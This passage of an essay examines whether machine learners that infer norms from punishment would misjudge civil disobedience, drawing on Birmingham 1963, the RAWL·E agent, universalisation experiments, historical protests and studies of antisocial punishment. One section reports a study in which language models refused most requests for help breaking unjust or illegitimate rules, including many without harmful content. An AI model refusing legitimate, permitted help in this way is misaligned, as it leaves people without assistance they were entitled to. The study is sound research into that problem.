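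An enforcement-based learner could also use the log. In the earlier example, the simple learner gave a score of 1 to civil-rights marches held without the commission's approval, and drunk driving might score nearly as high. If the records also showed that the marchers had protested openly and gone to jail for it, the learner could report that Birmingham forbade these marches and that some residents contested the rule. It would not report the rule against drunk driving as contested, because few people go to jail to protest that rule.

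The signs become less reliable once people know that showing them gets an institution's attention. Slavkovik and colleagues class someone as a troll only if he gives no reason for his act. The rich owner whose car speeds everywhere could say that speed limits ought to be abolished and that he will gladly pay the fine, and he would probably pass as a civil disobedient. A company could do the same for publicity if the fine cost less than an advertisement. Reviewers can tolerate a few such cases, but a large number would make the serious ones hard to find. Reviewers could start with the cases in which people risked the most, since someone who is pretending is less likely to accept five days in jail than a small fine.

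The reply also depends on who reviews the log. If Birmingham had kept one in 1963, the complaints would have gone to the city commission, whose members included Connor. A log would have been more useful to reviewers who had not made the rule and did not enforce it. Even they would have needed to interpret an empty log carefully, since severe penalties can keep a rule's opponents from coming forward.

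## Judging whether the rule deserves obedience

A learner that checks only for openness and sincerity cannot reliably tell Kim Davis from the Birmingham ministers. It also has to judge the rules they broke, and some researchers argue that this requires a standard independent of enforcement. Singh and Singh (2023) argue in *Norm Deviation in Multiagent Systems* that penalties cannot determine whether a violation was legitimate, because they should depend on its legitimacy. Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri (2025) make a related point about learning from any existing behaviour in *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents*. What people do does not show what they ought to do, so agents that copy a society's norms may spread its bad ones.

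Researchers have worked out three such standards in some detail: the values at stake when someone breaks a norm, the welfare of whoever is worst off, and what would happen if everyone felt free to break the rule.

### The reasons for breaking a norm

Singh and Singh list five reasons for breaking a norm: one's own interest, a client's interest, personal values, the public interest, and protest against the norm itself. They apply three tests to each reason, adapted from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Suppose a driverless car crosses to the wrong side of the road and its maker explains that it was avoiding a collision. The objective test is whether a collision was about to happen. The subjective test is whether the car's software predicted one. The practical test is whether it was wise, in that traffic, to risk several head-on crashes to avoid a minor one.

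Court cases illustrate the tests. In 1910 the Vermont Supreme Court considered the case of a man called Ploof, who had tied his family's boat to a stranger's dock during a storm. The owner's employee untied it, and the storm destroyed the boat and injured the family. The court held that necessity justified the trespass.

The same act can pass or fail the tests depending on the reason for it. Singh and Singh imagine a volunteer who helps poor borrowers fill in loan applications and overstates a client's income. If she does it to get the client a more expensive house, she may leave him with payments he cannot afford, and her reason fails the objective test. If she does it to offset the bank's bias against minorities, they think her reason may pass all three tests. A machine that learns norms from enforcement would observe the same false statement in both cases.

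Protest is the hardest case for these tests. Singh and Singh concede that people can usually apply the objective test to a protest only after seeing whether the norm survives. That makes a protest's validity depend on its success. A learner in 1963 would have had to wait to find out whether a protest was valid, and a just campaign that lost would never have counted as valid.

The practical test works better because Singh and Singh borrow its criteria from the political philosopher Iris Marion Young. The criteria require protesters to serve the public as a whole, side with people who lack political power, explain their reasons, aim to change the law, and stay peaceful. Singh and Singh think the boxer Muhammad Ali met these criteria when he refused to fight in Vietnam. The Birmingham marchers meet them too. Kasper does not, because the pupils he wanted to drive out of school had far less power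 than the people he spoke for.

Court rulings are a less reliable basis. Singh and Singh cite a Colorado baker who refused to make a cake for a same-sex wedding, and say his values did not excuse him, because such discrimination is illegal. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the baker in 2018, on the narrow ground that state officials had shown hostility to his religion. By the same reasoning from illegality, a café owner in segregated Birmingham would have been wrong to serve black and white customers at the same counter. Singh and Singh did not build an agent that uses their tests, and they thought the systems of the time could not judge protest, because doing so takes a long view of a society's past and future.

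### The welfare of the worst-off

Woodgate and colleagues built an agent called RAWL·E. It follows maximin, a principle Rawls defended, under which one should make the worst-off person as well off as possible.

After each action, the agent compares the lowest well-being in the group, m, with what it was a moment before. It then gives itself a bonus or a penalty F:

- F = +0.4 if m has risen
- F = 0 if m has not changed
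- F = −0.4 if m has fallen

It adds F to whatever reward it earned from the game and learns from the total. (This is the formal rule. In describing the experiments, Woodgate and colleagues say instead that the agent is penalised when it could have raised m and did not.)

Four agents gather berries, which they can eat, carry or throw to one another. In one version of the game, each agent has its own allotment, and some allotments grow far more berries than others. An agent's well-being is roughly the number of days it could live on its health and its stock of berries. For comparison, Woodgate and colleagues ran groups of ordinary learning agents that got no bonus or penalty for their effect on the worst-off. Both these agents and the RAWL·E agents earned 0.5 points for throwing a berry. The ordinary agents earned slightly more than the RAWL·E agents for finding and eating berries, so that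 the RAWL·E agents would not do better just by collecting more reward.

Each agent also records its habits as if-then rules, and a rule counts as a norm once 90% of the group shares it. The RAWL·E groups relied more on norms of sharing, such as throwing a berry when one is healthy, has some to spare and has a neighbour who is doing badly. Averages over 2,000 runs of the allotment game were as follows:

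| Measure | Ordinary agents | RAWL·E agents |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality of well-being (0 is perfect equality) | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Lowest well-being | 7.18 | 10.82 |
| Total well-being | 51.50 | 59.80 |
| Berries eaten by the agent that ate least | 3.79 | 4.50 |
| Total berries eaten | 18.94 | 20.60 |
| Steps survived, out of 50 | 47.36 | 48.19 |

The two differences in berries eaten were not statistically significant, and the gain in survival was tiny. The lowest well-being rose, as expected, since the agents earned a bonus for raising it. The rise in total well-being is more interesting, because helping the worst-off could have lowered the total.

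These agents never punished one another, and they had no unjust norm to break. The experiment therefore shows that agents with an outside standard can develop fairer norms, but not whether they could recognise when breaking an old norm is justified.

RAWL·E's way of applying maximin would have wrongly judged the Birmingham march a mistake. The module compares one moment with the next, and the march's immediate effect was to jail people who were already badly off. To approve of the march, a learner would have to compare life under the rule with life without it.

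Even then, the verdict depends on choosing maximin. Suppose a town has nine white residents with a well-being of 10 each and one black resident with a well-being of 2. Without segregation the nine would have 9 each and the tenth would have 8. Maximin favours ending segregation, because the lowest figure rises from 2 to 8. A learner that maximised the total would keep it, because the total falls from 92 to 89. (The figures are invented, and real segregation may well have lowered the total too.)

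### What if everyone felt free to do it?

People often object to an act by asking what would happen if everybody did it. Psychologists call this universalisation. *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* (Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2020) defines it as asking what would happen if everybody felt free to do the act. The words "felt free to" matter because society would collapse if everyone became a dentist, but it does fine when everyone is free to become one.

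In their model, the probability that somebody judges an act acceptable is

P(acceptable) = 1 / (1 + exp(τ[U(0) − U(n)] + β))

Here n is the number of people who would do the act if they felt free to. U(0) is how well things go if none of them does it, and U(n) is how well things go if all of them do. The constant τ sets how much the difference between U(n) and U(0) matters, and β sets which way people lean when the two are equal. With τ at 1 and β at 0, an act that would leave the group 2 units worse off has a 12% chance of seeming acceptable, and one that would leave it 2 units better off has an 88% chance.

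To test the model, Levine and colleagues told people about John, one of twenty holidaymakers who fish in a lake. A powerful new hook comes on sale. A couple of people can use it safely, but the fish will die out if more than seven do. John knows that nobody else is going to use the hook, so he would do no harm by using it. When none of the others wanted the hook, 76% of participants thought John could use it. When all of them wanted it but held back for the sake of the fish, only 44% did.

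A second experiment makes it unlikely that participants were taking the others' restraint as a sign of a norm, as an enforcement-based learner would. In both conditions, all the others refused to use the hook because they were attached to traditional fishing, but the hook threatened the fish in only one. When there was no threat, 93% of participants thought John could use the hook, compared with 51% when there was. A learner that looked only at the others' attitudes would have given the same answer in both conditions.

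Not everyone reasons this way. In another experiment, 55% of participants always accepted John using the hook and 18% never did. Only 27% changed their answer according to how many others wanted it.

John's village had no rule against the hook, but *When it is not out of line to get out of line* (Kwon, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) studied an established rule, the one against jumping a queue. Participants watched clips from a video game in which eight characters line up to collect water and one of them leaves the line. The researchers made 39 maps, including some where everybody could have walked straight to a wide pond without getting in anyone's way and others where they would have collided in a narrow gap. To measure this, they simulated what would happen on each map if all eight headed straight for the water.

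None of the 49 people who gave moral judgements thought that leaving the line was always wrong. A statistical model that combined the simulated free-for-all with the actual effects of one person leaving the line had a correlation of 0.89 with their average judgements. Without the free-for-all the correlation fell to 0.84, so universalisation improved the model a little. It helped to predict the answers of 64% of the participants. *How universal is universalization?* reports that universalisation played an important part in all 20 countries in a video-game study of 2,652 people, though more in some than in others.

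A related standard is what the people affected would agree to. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, give the example of taking coffee from a colleague's desk, which may be fine if you know she would consent. Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2022), in *When rules are over-ruled*, propose that people decide whether a rule can be broken by imagining the bargain the parties would strike, and report experiments suggesting that people sometimes do this.

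Agreement protects minorities better than universalisation if universalisation counts only total welfare. Kwon and colleagues ask whether an act could pass a test of total welfare while consistently harming particular people. Segregation does this in the invented town above, but the tenth resident would presumably refuse to agree to it.

All these studies describe how people judge. Awad and colleagues say that theirs is about what people think is right rather than what is right. A designer who built universalisation into a learner would also need to argue that it is a good test, as philosophers have done since Kant.

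### Universalising the Birmingham march

To apply the test to the march, a learner has to decide what everyone would be free to do. Suppose it chooses "walk along the pavement in an orderly group without the commission's approval". The march then passes the test. Other groups already held parades with just a clerk's permit, so not many more people would march than before. The pavements would be a little busier now and then, and residents whom no official would listen to could make their case in public.

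Now suppose the learner chooses "disobey any court order that one believes to be unjust". Many people who lose in court believe the order against them is unjust. If they all felt free to disobey, courts could protect nobody, including the black pupils whom a federal order protected from Kasper, so the march fails the test under this description. Justice Stewart made nearly the same argument when he said that no man can be judge in his own case. The previous description gives the same verdict as the Supreme Court's 1969 ruling, and this one gives the same verdict as its 1967 ruling.

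Levine and colleagues recognise that one act can fit more than one principle. When John uses the hook, the principle could be that everybody may use it, or that everybody named John may. We can therefore excuse anyone by describing the principle narrowly enough, or condemn most reformers by describing it broadly enough.

A reasonable description between these extremes is "march peacefully in defiance of an order when officials refuse to consider giving you a permit". Few people are in that position, and those who are have hardly any other way to be heard in time, so little would go wrong if all of them felt free to march. The description does not justify Kasper's actions, because he was trying to keep children out of a school. The learner still has to judge which details belong in the description, but it can do so by considering who would gain and who would suffer, without counting arrests.

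Imagining what the residents would agree to gives the same result. Black residents would not have accepted a system in which the clerk issued permits to every group except theirs, and the other groups would have lost little if he had treated everyone alike. Many white residents in 1963 would have rejected equal treatment if asked. So the learner would have to work out what each side could fairly insist on, which is harder than predicting what each would say.

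### Whether language models apply such a standard

Language models are trained on a great deal of writing about justice, so they might be able to judge rules without a special module. *When to Make Exceptions* (2022) tested models against people's judgements about breaking rules, including those of 403 people on queue-jumping. Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, examined how models respond when a user asks for help breaking a rule.

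Pattison and colleagues used a language model to write 1,290 requests. Some were controls, in which the rule was fair and the user had no good excuse. In the rest, there was good reason to break the rule because the authority had no right to make it, the rule was unjust or absurd, officials were applying it unfairly, or the user had a strong case for an exception. The authorities ranged from national governments to landlords and sports clubs. The researchers sent the requests to 18 model configurations from seven families, and GPT-5.4 classified the answers without being told which model had written them.

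The models gave usable help in 24.6% of the cases where there was good reason to break the rule and in 4.2% of the controls. They distinguished between the two but usually declined in both. They helped more often in cases involving an illegitimate authority (32.9%) than in cases of justified exception (22.7%), a category that includes civil disobedience.

Many of the requests involved dual-use content, such as hacking knowledge that others could use to cause harm, which explains part of the models' caution. But the models still refused 59.6% of the requests without such content.

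The models discussed whether the rule deserved to be followed in 57.5% of the cases with a good reason to break it, compared with 4.5% of the controls. Even then, they often declined the request. This suggests that the models can recognize that something is wrong with a rule, but that some other part of their training determines how they respond.

The models differed greatly. GPT-5.4-mini helped in 7.7% of the cases with a good reason, and the other four GPT-5.4 configurations helped in no more than 10.8%. Grok-4 helped in 58.0% of these cases, but also in 33.5% of the controls. Pattison and colleagues conclude that Grok-4 was more permissive and no more discriminating. This is fair if one compares ratios, since Grok-4 was only 1.7 times as likely to help when there was a good reason, while the average for the models was 5.9 times. In percentage points, however, the difference between its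 two rates was 24.5, slightly above the average of 20.4. They found that Claude and Gemini did best at considering whether a rule was legitimate, though no model helped often in the cases with a good reason and rarely in the controls.

"Refusal" includes answers that offered sympathy or suggested a formal complaint, because only help in getting round the rule counted as helping. A model could also judge a rule unjust and still decline to help break it. The 57.5% figure comes closer to measuring judgement, but it counts any real discussion of the rule, whatever the model concluded. It is probably also too high, because GPT-5.4 tended to find such discussion where human reviewers did not. GPT-5.4 also labelled about 70% of the refusals as having some separate harm as a ground, again more often than the reviewers thought right.

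The test measures refusal after safety training, in which developers teach models to turn down harmful requests. The models read a description of a rule but did not see it enforced, so the results are weak evidence of what a system that learns from enforcement would conclude from a record of arrests. They do show that being able to question rules is not enough if the system is trained to act as though every rule deserved obedience.

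The results are also dated, because companies have since replaced the models, which were current in early 2026, and nobody appears to have published a repeat with their successors. In *Blind Refusal*, a post about the paper in the Philosophy of Computing newsletter, the team mentions a follow-up study in which models were also too deferential when users wanted to evade the orders of authoritarian governments.

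### How independent the standard is

A standard that does not come from punishment, such as a court ruling, may still come from the society that did the punishing. Alabama's courts, for example, upheld the case against Shuttlesworth. Maximin needs a measure of well-being, and a city that neglected its black residents may not have kept good records of theirs. Everyone in a queue for water agrees that waiting is a harm, but Connor could have listed the loss of "good order" among the harms of a march.

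A current language model will readily agree that the Birmingham march was justified, but it has learned from decades of books and articles by people who think so. Its answer is poor evidence of how a model trained on Alabama's newspapers up to 1963 would have judged the march.

The standard can still be useful if it contains some of a society's errors, as long as they differ from those of the police. King cited the First Amendment and Christian theologians, whom his opponents also claimed to respect. When a society professes equality but enforces segregation, its stated principles are evidence against its practice, and a machine that learns only from arrest records will miss that evidence.

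Someone also has to choose the standard. Kenward and Sinclair object that engineers who encode better values are encoding their own outlook, and this objection applies to maximin as much as to any list of rules. Singh and Singh acknowledge that their framework reflects Western democratic thinking, and suggest that an agent could adapt its decisions to the local culture. An agent that did so in Birmingham could have adopted the commission's point of view.

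Woodgate and colleagues recommend drawing on several principles, since any one of them can give strange results. A learner could report what each standard implies and leave people to deal with the disagreements. The standards would mostly agree about the march, provided the learner applied maximin to the rule and described the march sensibly. In the invented town, reviewers would at least see that the case for segregation depended on ignoring who was made worse off. Choosing which standards to include would still need some public process, but any single choice would have less effect on the judgment.

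### Obvious and contested injustices

The test by Pattison and colleagues includes the reverse of Kim Davis's case. One of its examples of an indefensible rule is a law that makes a clerk deny marriage licences to same-sex couples when the clerk wants to issue them. Outwardly, that clerk and Davis could be identical. The test's designers had already judged the law discriminatory, so the test treats the clerk's cause as just. Davis would disagree, but most people who accept that judgement will think the test gets the case right.

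Pattison and colleagues deliberately kept to easy cases, discarding any in which a politically moderate, impartial person would need persuading that the rule was unjust. This makes sense for a first test, since a refusal is hard to criticise when the rule is debatable. But it excludes many of the cases reformers face. King wrote his letter from jail in reply to eight white clergymen, moderates by the standards of Alabama, who had called the demonstrations "unwise and untimely". If those clergymen had judged the cases, the Birmingham march might have been excluded.

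A learner could also make many errors in contested cases. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 punished acts were justified, and that the learner judges both justified and unjustified acts with 90% accuracy. It will rightly exempt 45 justified acts and wrongly exempt 95 unjustified ones, so about two-thirds of its exemptions will be mistakes. If its accuracy falls to 70%, it will exempt 35 justified acts and 285 unjustified ones, and nearly nine in ten exemptions will be mistakes. If half of all punished acts were justified, only three in ten exemptions would be mistakes at the same 70% accuracy. How far a learner should trust its own judgement over the punisher's therefore depends a good deal on how often punished acts are justified.

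## How well punishment has tracked wrongdoing

The police mostly arrest people for acts that hardly anyone thinks are right, such as theft, assault and drunk driving. For crime as a whole in a reasonably just society, a defender of enforcement-based learning can therefore fairly call the Birmingham marchers a rare exception. But this reply is weak for open lawbreaking in a political cause, because the authorities have often punished people whom almost everyone now admires, usually with the public's approval at the time.

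### Abolitionists, suffragists and Freedom Riders

American authorities punished opponents of slavery who helped people escape it. In 1844 the sea captain Jonathan Walker tried to take seven enslaved men from Florida to the Bahamas, and a federal marshal branded his hand with the letters SS, for "slave stealer". The minister Calvin Fairbank spent about seventeen years in prison in Kentucky for helping people escape. In 1858 a crowd in Ohio freed John Price from slave catchers, and a federal grand jury indicted 37 of the rescuers. Juries convicted two of them, who got 60 and 20 days in jail. Ohio officials then arrested the slave catchers for kidnapping, and the two sides agreed to drop the remaining cases. Somebody learning norms from these arrests in Ohio would have concluded that both helping Price and capturing him were forbidden.

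Slavery's enforcers punished the enslaved far more often than they punished abolitionists. Owners and overseers whipped people for running away, working slowly or answering back, and seldom left a court record. Almost four million people were enslaved in the United States in 1860. If their punishments are counted, it is no longer obvious that most punishment in the slave states fell on wrongdoers.

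Britain and the United States both imprisoned women who campaigned for the vote. British police arrested more than 1,300 people between 1906 and 1914, and about 1,000 women went to prison, where doctors force-fed many of those who refused to eat. In Washington, members of the National Woman's Party began picketing the White House in January 1917. The police arrested about 500 women, many for obstructing traffic, and 168 served sentences. In 1918 an appeals court ruled that some of the arrests had been unlawful.

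Not every jailed suffragist is an example of mistaken punishment. British militants smashed windows, set fire to empty buildings and planted bombs, and in 1913 a court sentenced their leader, Emmeline Pankhurst, to three years for inciting an attack on David Lloyd George's unfinished country house. One can support votes for women and still think arson deserved a prison sentence. A learner that classed arson as wrong would have been right, whatever it concluded about the cause. The White House pickets are a clearer example of mistaken punishment, since they mostly stood on the pavement holding banners.

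The Freedom Riders of 1961 arguably broke no valid law. The U.S. Supreme Court had twice banned segregation in interstate travel, and southern states had largely ignored the rulings. According to *1961*, a history on the journalist Bill Moyers's website, the Congress of Racial Equality sent mixed-race groups of volunteers south by bus to press the federal government to act. Segregationists firebombed one bus in Anniston, Alabama. In Birmingham, members of the Ku Klux Klan attacked the passengers as they got off, and the police arrived only after the beatings. Mississippi's police then arrested more than 300 riders over the summer, as Pop History Dig's *Buses Are A'Comin'* recounts. A machine learning from police conduct in those two states would have recorded hundreds of punishments for sitting on a bus or in a waiting room, and few for beating the riders.

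### What the public thought

Polls from the 1960s suggest that a designer often could not have corrected for biased police by asking the public instead. In a Gallup poll of May and June 1961, held in the Roper Center's archive of opinion surveys, 61% of those asked disapproved of what the Freedom Riders were doing and 22% approved. Gallup put the question only to the 67% of its sample who had given an answer when asked who the riders were, so these figures amount to about 41% and 15% of all adults.

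Most people also doubted that protest worked. In the same poll, 57% said that sit-ins, freedom buses and other demonstrations would hurt black people's chances of integration in the South. Gallup reports that 60% said in June 1963 that mass demonstrations hurt the cause of racial equality, and 74% said so in May 1964.

Martin Luther King's public ratings worsened towards the end of his life. Gallup's *Martin Luther King Jr* reports ratings of 41% positive and 37% negative in 1963, and 32% positive and 63% negative in 1966. People were rating the man, not just his lawbreaking, and by 1966 he had criticised the Vietnam War and taken his campaign to Chicago to demand an end to housing discrimination. Pew Research Center's *How public attitudes toward Martin Luther King Jr. have changed* (2023) reports that 94% of Americans had a favourable opinion of him in 2011.

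The national averages also hide a large disagreement. In May 1963, just after the Birmingham campaign, 92% of black Americans viewed King favourably, compared with 35% of white Americans. A learner that gave every respondent equal weight would have followed the white majority, while one that gave most weight to the people who lived under segregation would have reached the favourable view of King that most Americans share today. Choosing between these weightings is a moral decision that can't be made from the polls alone.

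Some people who disapproved of the protests supported the protesters' demands. In October 1964, 73% of respondents told Gallup that black Americans should stop demonstrating now that they had made their point. PBS reports that the public approved of the new Civil Rights Act by 58% to 31% that same month. A learner that treated hostility to the marches as support for segregation would have misread many of these people. It would have done better to collect separate judgments of the rule, the protesters' aims and their methods.

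### Defiance in a bad cause

Segregationists defied the law on principle too, and some of them held high office. In September 1962 Ross Barnett, the governor of Mississippi, blocked James Meredith, a black air force veteran, from enrolling at the state university, which federal courts had ordered to admit him. A federal appeals court found Barnett in contempt and threatened him with arrest and a fine of $10,000 a day. When federal marshals brought Meredith to the campus, a riot broke out and two people died. Barnett never went to jail or paid the fine, and in 1965 the court dropped the case.

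His case supports the defenders of punishment in one respect, because a court threatened a man who was in the wrong. But the court never carried out the threat. A learner that counted only completed punishments would have recorded more than 300 against the Freedom Riders in Mississippi and none against the governor. Officials who break the law can often call on lawyers, police and political allies, so records of punishment are likely to understate how much principled lawbreaking has served bad causes.

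A defiant governor had more public support than the Freedom Riders. In 1957 the governor of Arkansas posted the National Guard outside a high school in Little Rock to keep black pupils out. Gallup found that, among people who had heard about the trouble, 42% thought he had done the right thing and 47% the wrong thing. His support was nearly twice that of the Freedom Riders four years later among people who had heard of them, though the questions were worded differently.

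### Which dissenters people remember

Lists of punished reformers are a poor guide to how often punished dissenters are right. Schools teach children about King and Pankhurst, but few people remember Irwin Schiff, who insisted that no law required Americans to pay income tax and died in federal custody in 2015 while serving a sentence of more than twelve years.

Suppose a country has seen 200 campaigns of deliberate lawbreaking, 40 of them for good causes. Its history books cover half of the good campaigns and one in twenty of the bad ones. Readers will know of 20 good campaigns and 8 bad ones, and may think about 71% of such campaigns were for good causes when the true figure is 20%.

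Memory can also lead people to undercount the punished dissenters who were right. A just campaign that failed may have left no trace, or people may still think it was wrong because they grew up under the rule it failed to change. Barnett looks obviously wrong today partly because his side lost. This does not make his cause any better, but it means that nobody can list every punished dissenter and judge each one from a neutral position, so the true proportion who were right is unknown.

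Even so, punishment can be good evidence in general and poor evidence about protest. Imagine a city whose police punish 10,000 acts in a year:

| Type of act | Punished | Actually wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary offences | 9,900 | 9,504 | 96% |
| Open protests | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| All acts | 10,000 | 9,534 | 95% |

A learner that treats every punished act as wrong will be right 95% of the time, which may satisfy its designers. But it will be wrong 70% of the time when the punished act is a protest. An auditor who checked 200 randomly chosen punished acts would find only two protests on average, and would have about a 13% chance of finding none.

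Treating protests separately also reduces the risk of mistaken exemptions. If a learner that judges acts with 70% accuracy reviewed everything the police punished, most of the acts it exempted would be unjustified. If it reviewed only the protests, it would rightly exempt 49 and wrongly exempt 9, so about 16% of its exemptions would be mistakes. A cautious designer could therefore let the learner follow the police on burglary and use its own judgement on open protests. This works only if protests are justified as often as the example assumes. Where most protesters resemble Kasper, the same policy would excuse a lot of wrongdoing.

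The figure of 95% for the share of punished acts that are wrong assumes a fairly just city. If we add 30,000 punishments of enslaved people for running away or disobeying their owners, the share falls to about 24%. Defenders who appeal to the generally sound record of punishment are therefore assuming that the society is fairly just.

### Punishing people who co-operate

People can disagree about who was in the right in historical cases. Economists have avoided some of that disagreement by running games in which they can see exactly who helped the group and who punished whom.

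Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran such a game with 1,120 university students in 16 cities. Students played anonymously in groups of four. In each of ten rounds, every player received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common project. Each token contributed paid every player in the group 0.4 tokens, so the giver lost 0.6 tokens while the group as a whole gained 0.6. Each player earned 32 tokens in a round if everyone contributed everything, compared with 20 if no one contributed.

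The students played this game both with and without punishment. With punishment, they saw what the others had given and could then pay to reduce one another's earnings. Each token a student spent took three from the target. Herrmann and colleagues called punishment antisocial when the target had given at least as much as the punisher.

Antisocial punishment occurred in all 16 cities, but there was far more of it in some than in others. In Boston, students almost always punished those who gave less than they did. In some other cities, they punished people who had given as much or more about as harshly as people who had given less. The more antisocial punishment a city had, the less its students contributed, with a correlation of −0.90 across the 16 cities. These are the average contributions in six of them, out of 20 tokens:

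| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 |
| Minsk | 10.5 | 12.9 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

The chance to punish raised contributions in 11 cities and made no significant difference in the other five. Earlier experiments of this design in the United States and western Europe had always found an increase, so researchers who looked only there would have viewed punishment too favourably.

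Revenge seems to explain part of the result. Students who had been punished in one round punished high contributors more in the next, although they did not know who had punished them. Herrmann and colleagues also mention possible motives such as a taste for dominance, resentment of people who make others look bad, and a wish to punish anyone who behaves unusually. The last is the most worrying for a machine that learns norms from punishment, because people with this motive would punish both reformers and cheats.

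The definition makes punishment look somewhat worse than it was. If two players both kept all their tokens and one punished the other, the punishment counted as antisocial, even though the target was a free-rider. Andrews (2024), in *Who punishes*, reanalysed the same data by how much the target had given, and found that higher contributors consistently received less punishment. Low contributors sometimes punished high contributors, but they punished other low contributors more often. A learner that compared punishment rates across levels of giving would therefore usually have concluded, correctly, that the group objected more to keeping tokens than to sharing them. The evidence for this would have been much less clear in Athens than in Boston.

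Antisocial punishment was harsher in countries with a weaker rule of law, and in those where survey respondents were more tolerant of tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare-dodging. This suggests that a learner could set its initial trust in punishers partly by how well a country's courts and police work. But a single score for the whole country would have helped little in 1963, when federal courts and Birmingham's police disagreed about segregation. The evidence is also limited because the students were strangers playing for tokens and had no way to protest against a rule.

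### Enforcing a norm without believing in it

People sometimes punish dissenters they privately agree with. Willer, Kuwabara and Macy (2009), in *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms*, proposed that people who have gone along with a group under pressure punish dissenters to show that their own agreement was sincere.

In their first experiment, 52 students each tasted three samples of non-alcoholic wine. All three came from the same bottle, but the researchers had added vinegar to the third. Each student first read the ratings of four other tasters, who were in fact simulated by a computer. These four praised the first wine and rated the second, which was identical, even lower than the one with vinegar. After the student rated the wines, a fifth simulated taster rated the first two equally. The students then graded one another's skill as tasters. Half believed the group would see their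 grades, and half believed the grades were private.

Of the 51 students whose data remained, 27 conformed by rating the second wine below the first. These students favoured the tasters who had agreed with the majority over the lone dissenter when they graded in public, but favoured the dissenter when they graded in private. The other students favoured the dissenter both in public and in private.

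The second experiment replaced the wine with a passage of academic nonsense, which the researchers attributed to a Harvard professor. Its 76 students gave the passage an average of 1.56 out of 4 when they graded it privately, and 2.73 after four simulated readers had praised it. Those who had praised it then marked down a lone critic, but again only when others could see. In private they graded the critic about the same as everyone else.

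These were small experiments, and a bad grade for wine-tasting is a very mild sanction. The students also wouldn't go along with everything. In a pilot study with 18 people, they rejected the simulated tasters' praise for wine with vinegar in it. Willer and colleagues suggest that people may need to be somewhat unsure of their own view before they will enforce the opposite one, unless the pressure is severe.

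The finding is still a problem for a learner, because public punishments are the ones it is most likely to see. A learner that had watched the wine-tasters grade each other in public would have inferred that they sincerely objected to the dissenter's rating. A third experiment by the same team found that human observers also see someone who enforces a norm as a genuine supporter of it. Observers can therefore overestimate how many people believe in a rule. The sociologist Hubert O'Gorman found that most white Americans in 1968 substantially overestimated other white people's support for segregation.

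A learner that reports only the norms in force can correctly list a rule that people enforce insincerely, since they do expect one another to follow it. But it would be mistaken to report that they approve of the rule. Anonymous surveys or secret ballots would be better evidence of approval than public rebukes, however numerous.

### Resenting people who refuse

People who have taken part in something wrong may have a motive to dislike anyone who refused. Monin, Sawyer and Marquez (2008), in *The Rejection of Moral Rebels*, tested this with a made-up burglary. Participants picked the most likely culprit from three suspects. The researchers wrote the descriptions so that the evidence pointed to the only black suspect. Participants then read a form supposedly filled in by another participant, who had either accused the same man or refused to choose, calling the task offensive. Other people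 judged the refuser without having done the task.

In a version with 117 men, those who had accused the black suspect gave an obedient peer an average rating of 1.63 and the rebel 0.53. They seemed to dislike the rebel because they believed the rebel would look down on them. People who had only observed did not share this dislike. *Do-gooder derogation* (2011) describes observers as preferring the rebel, but according to the figures in Replication Index's *Estimating Reproducibility of Psychology (No. 43)*, that preference was not statistically significant in either of the first two burglary studies. It was significant in a separate study of 60 people about writing a speech against one's own opinion.

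FORRT's *The rejection of moral rebels*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists two attempts to repeat the work, both of which failed. The better documented one repeated a fourth study, in which participants who first wrote about a value important to them no longer resented the rebel. According to *Resenting moral rebels* (Reinhart, 2017), the 75 people in the replication took part online instead of in a laboratory. *Confounds in “Failed” Replications* objects that the online version did not reproduce the writing exercise properly, since the typical essay was 29 words long, compared with 112 in the original.

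The online participants rated the obedient peer higher than the rebel (0.98 versus 0.27), but a gap of that size could easily have arisen by chance in such a small sample. The effect is plausible but not established, and if it is real, it may be smaller than it first appeared.

If people sometimes punish others to avoid admitting their own wrongdoing, a learner trying to explain a punishment has reason to consider shame as a motive, along with self-interest and bias. A café owner who has always refused black customers has more to lose by admitting that a sit-in is justified than a tourist who sees it through the window, so the tourist's disapproval would be better evidence of wrongdoing than the owner's.

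In *Why Moral Progress is Annoying*, Westra and Kelly (2024) explain hostility to reformers differently, without relying on guilt. They argue that people have mental habits for learning local norms and following them without effort. When the norms change, these habits no longer fit, and people feel awkward and irritated, like a tourist who keeps looking the wrong way before crossing a road. They call this feeling "affective friction". People then take their irritation as a sign that the reformers' complaint is trivial. In 1975, for example, the *New York Times* reported that employers told women who complained of sexual harassment that they were prudish and could not take a joke.

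On this account, irritation is evidence that a norm is new, but not of whether it is good. By Bayes' rule, if people are equally likely to be annoyed by a good new norm and a bad one, their annoyance should not change the learner's estimate of whether the norm is good. Many of the sanctions a machine would observe in daily life are signs of annoyance, such as sighs, sarcasm and rolled eyes. It could reasonably use them to learn what people are used to, but should be slow to treat them as evidence that a critic is mistaken.

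Westra and Kelly consider the objection that friction works like an immune system, protecting a society from bad new norms even though it also rejects a few good ones. They accept that friction sometimes keeps out harmful norms, but deny that it does so by detecting harm. A rule of rejecting every proposed change would keep out harmful norms too. How good such a rule is depends on how many proposed changes are bad, and people who are irritated by a change have not investigated that.

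Their essay is a philosophical argument supported by examples. Most of the examples come from reforms that the writers favour, so they are open to the selection effect described above. But the argument does not depend on the examples being typical, only on people feeling much the same irritation at a change for the worse, which seems likely.

### How much reform owed to lawbreaking

Suppose reformers were often right and the authorities often punished them anyway. A learner's misjudgment of these reformers would matter less if lawful argument, court rulings or economic change had brought about the reforms without them.

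Britain's abolition of slavery lends some support to that view. Campaigners worked mainly by lawful means, and in 1792 about 390,000 people signed petitions against the slave trade, which Parliament ended in 1807. The historian Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that abolition came when the sugar colonies were losing economic importance. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the trade was still valuable when Britain gave it up.

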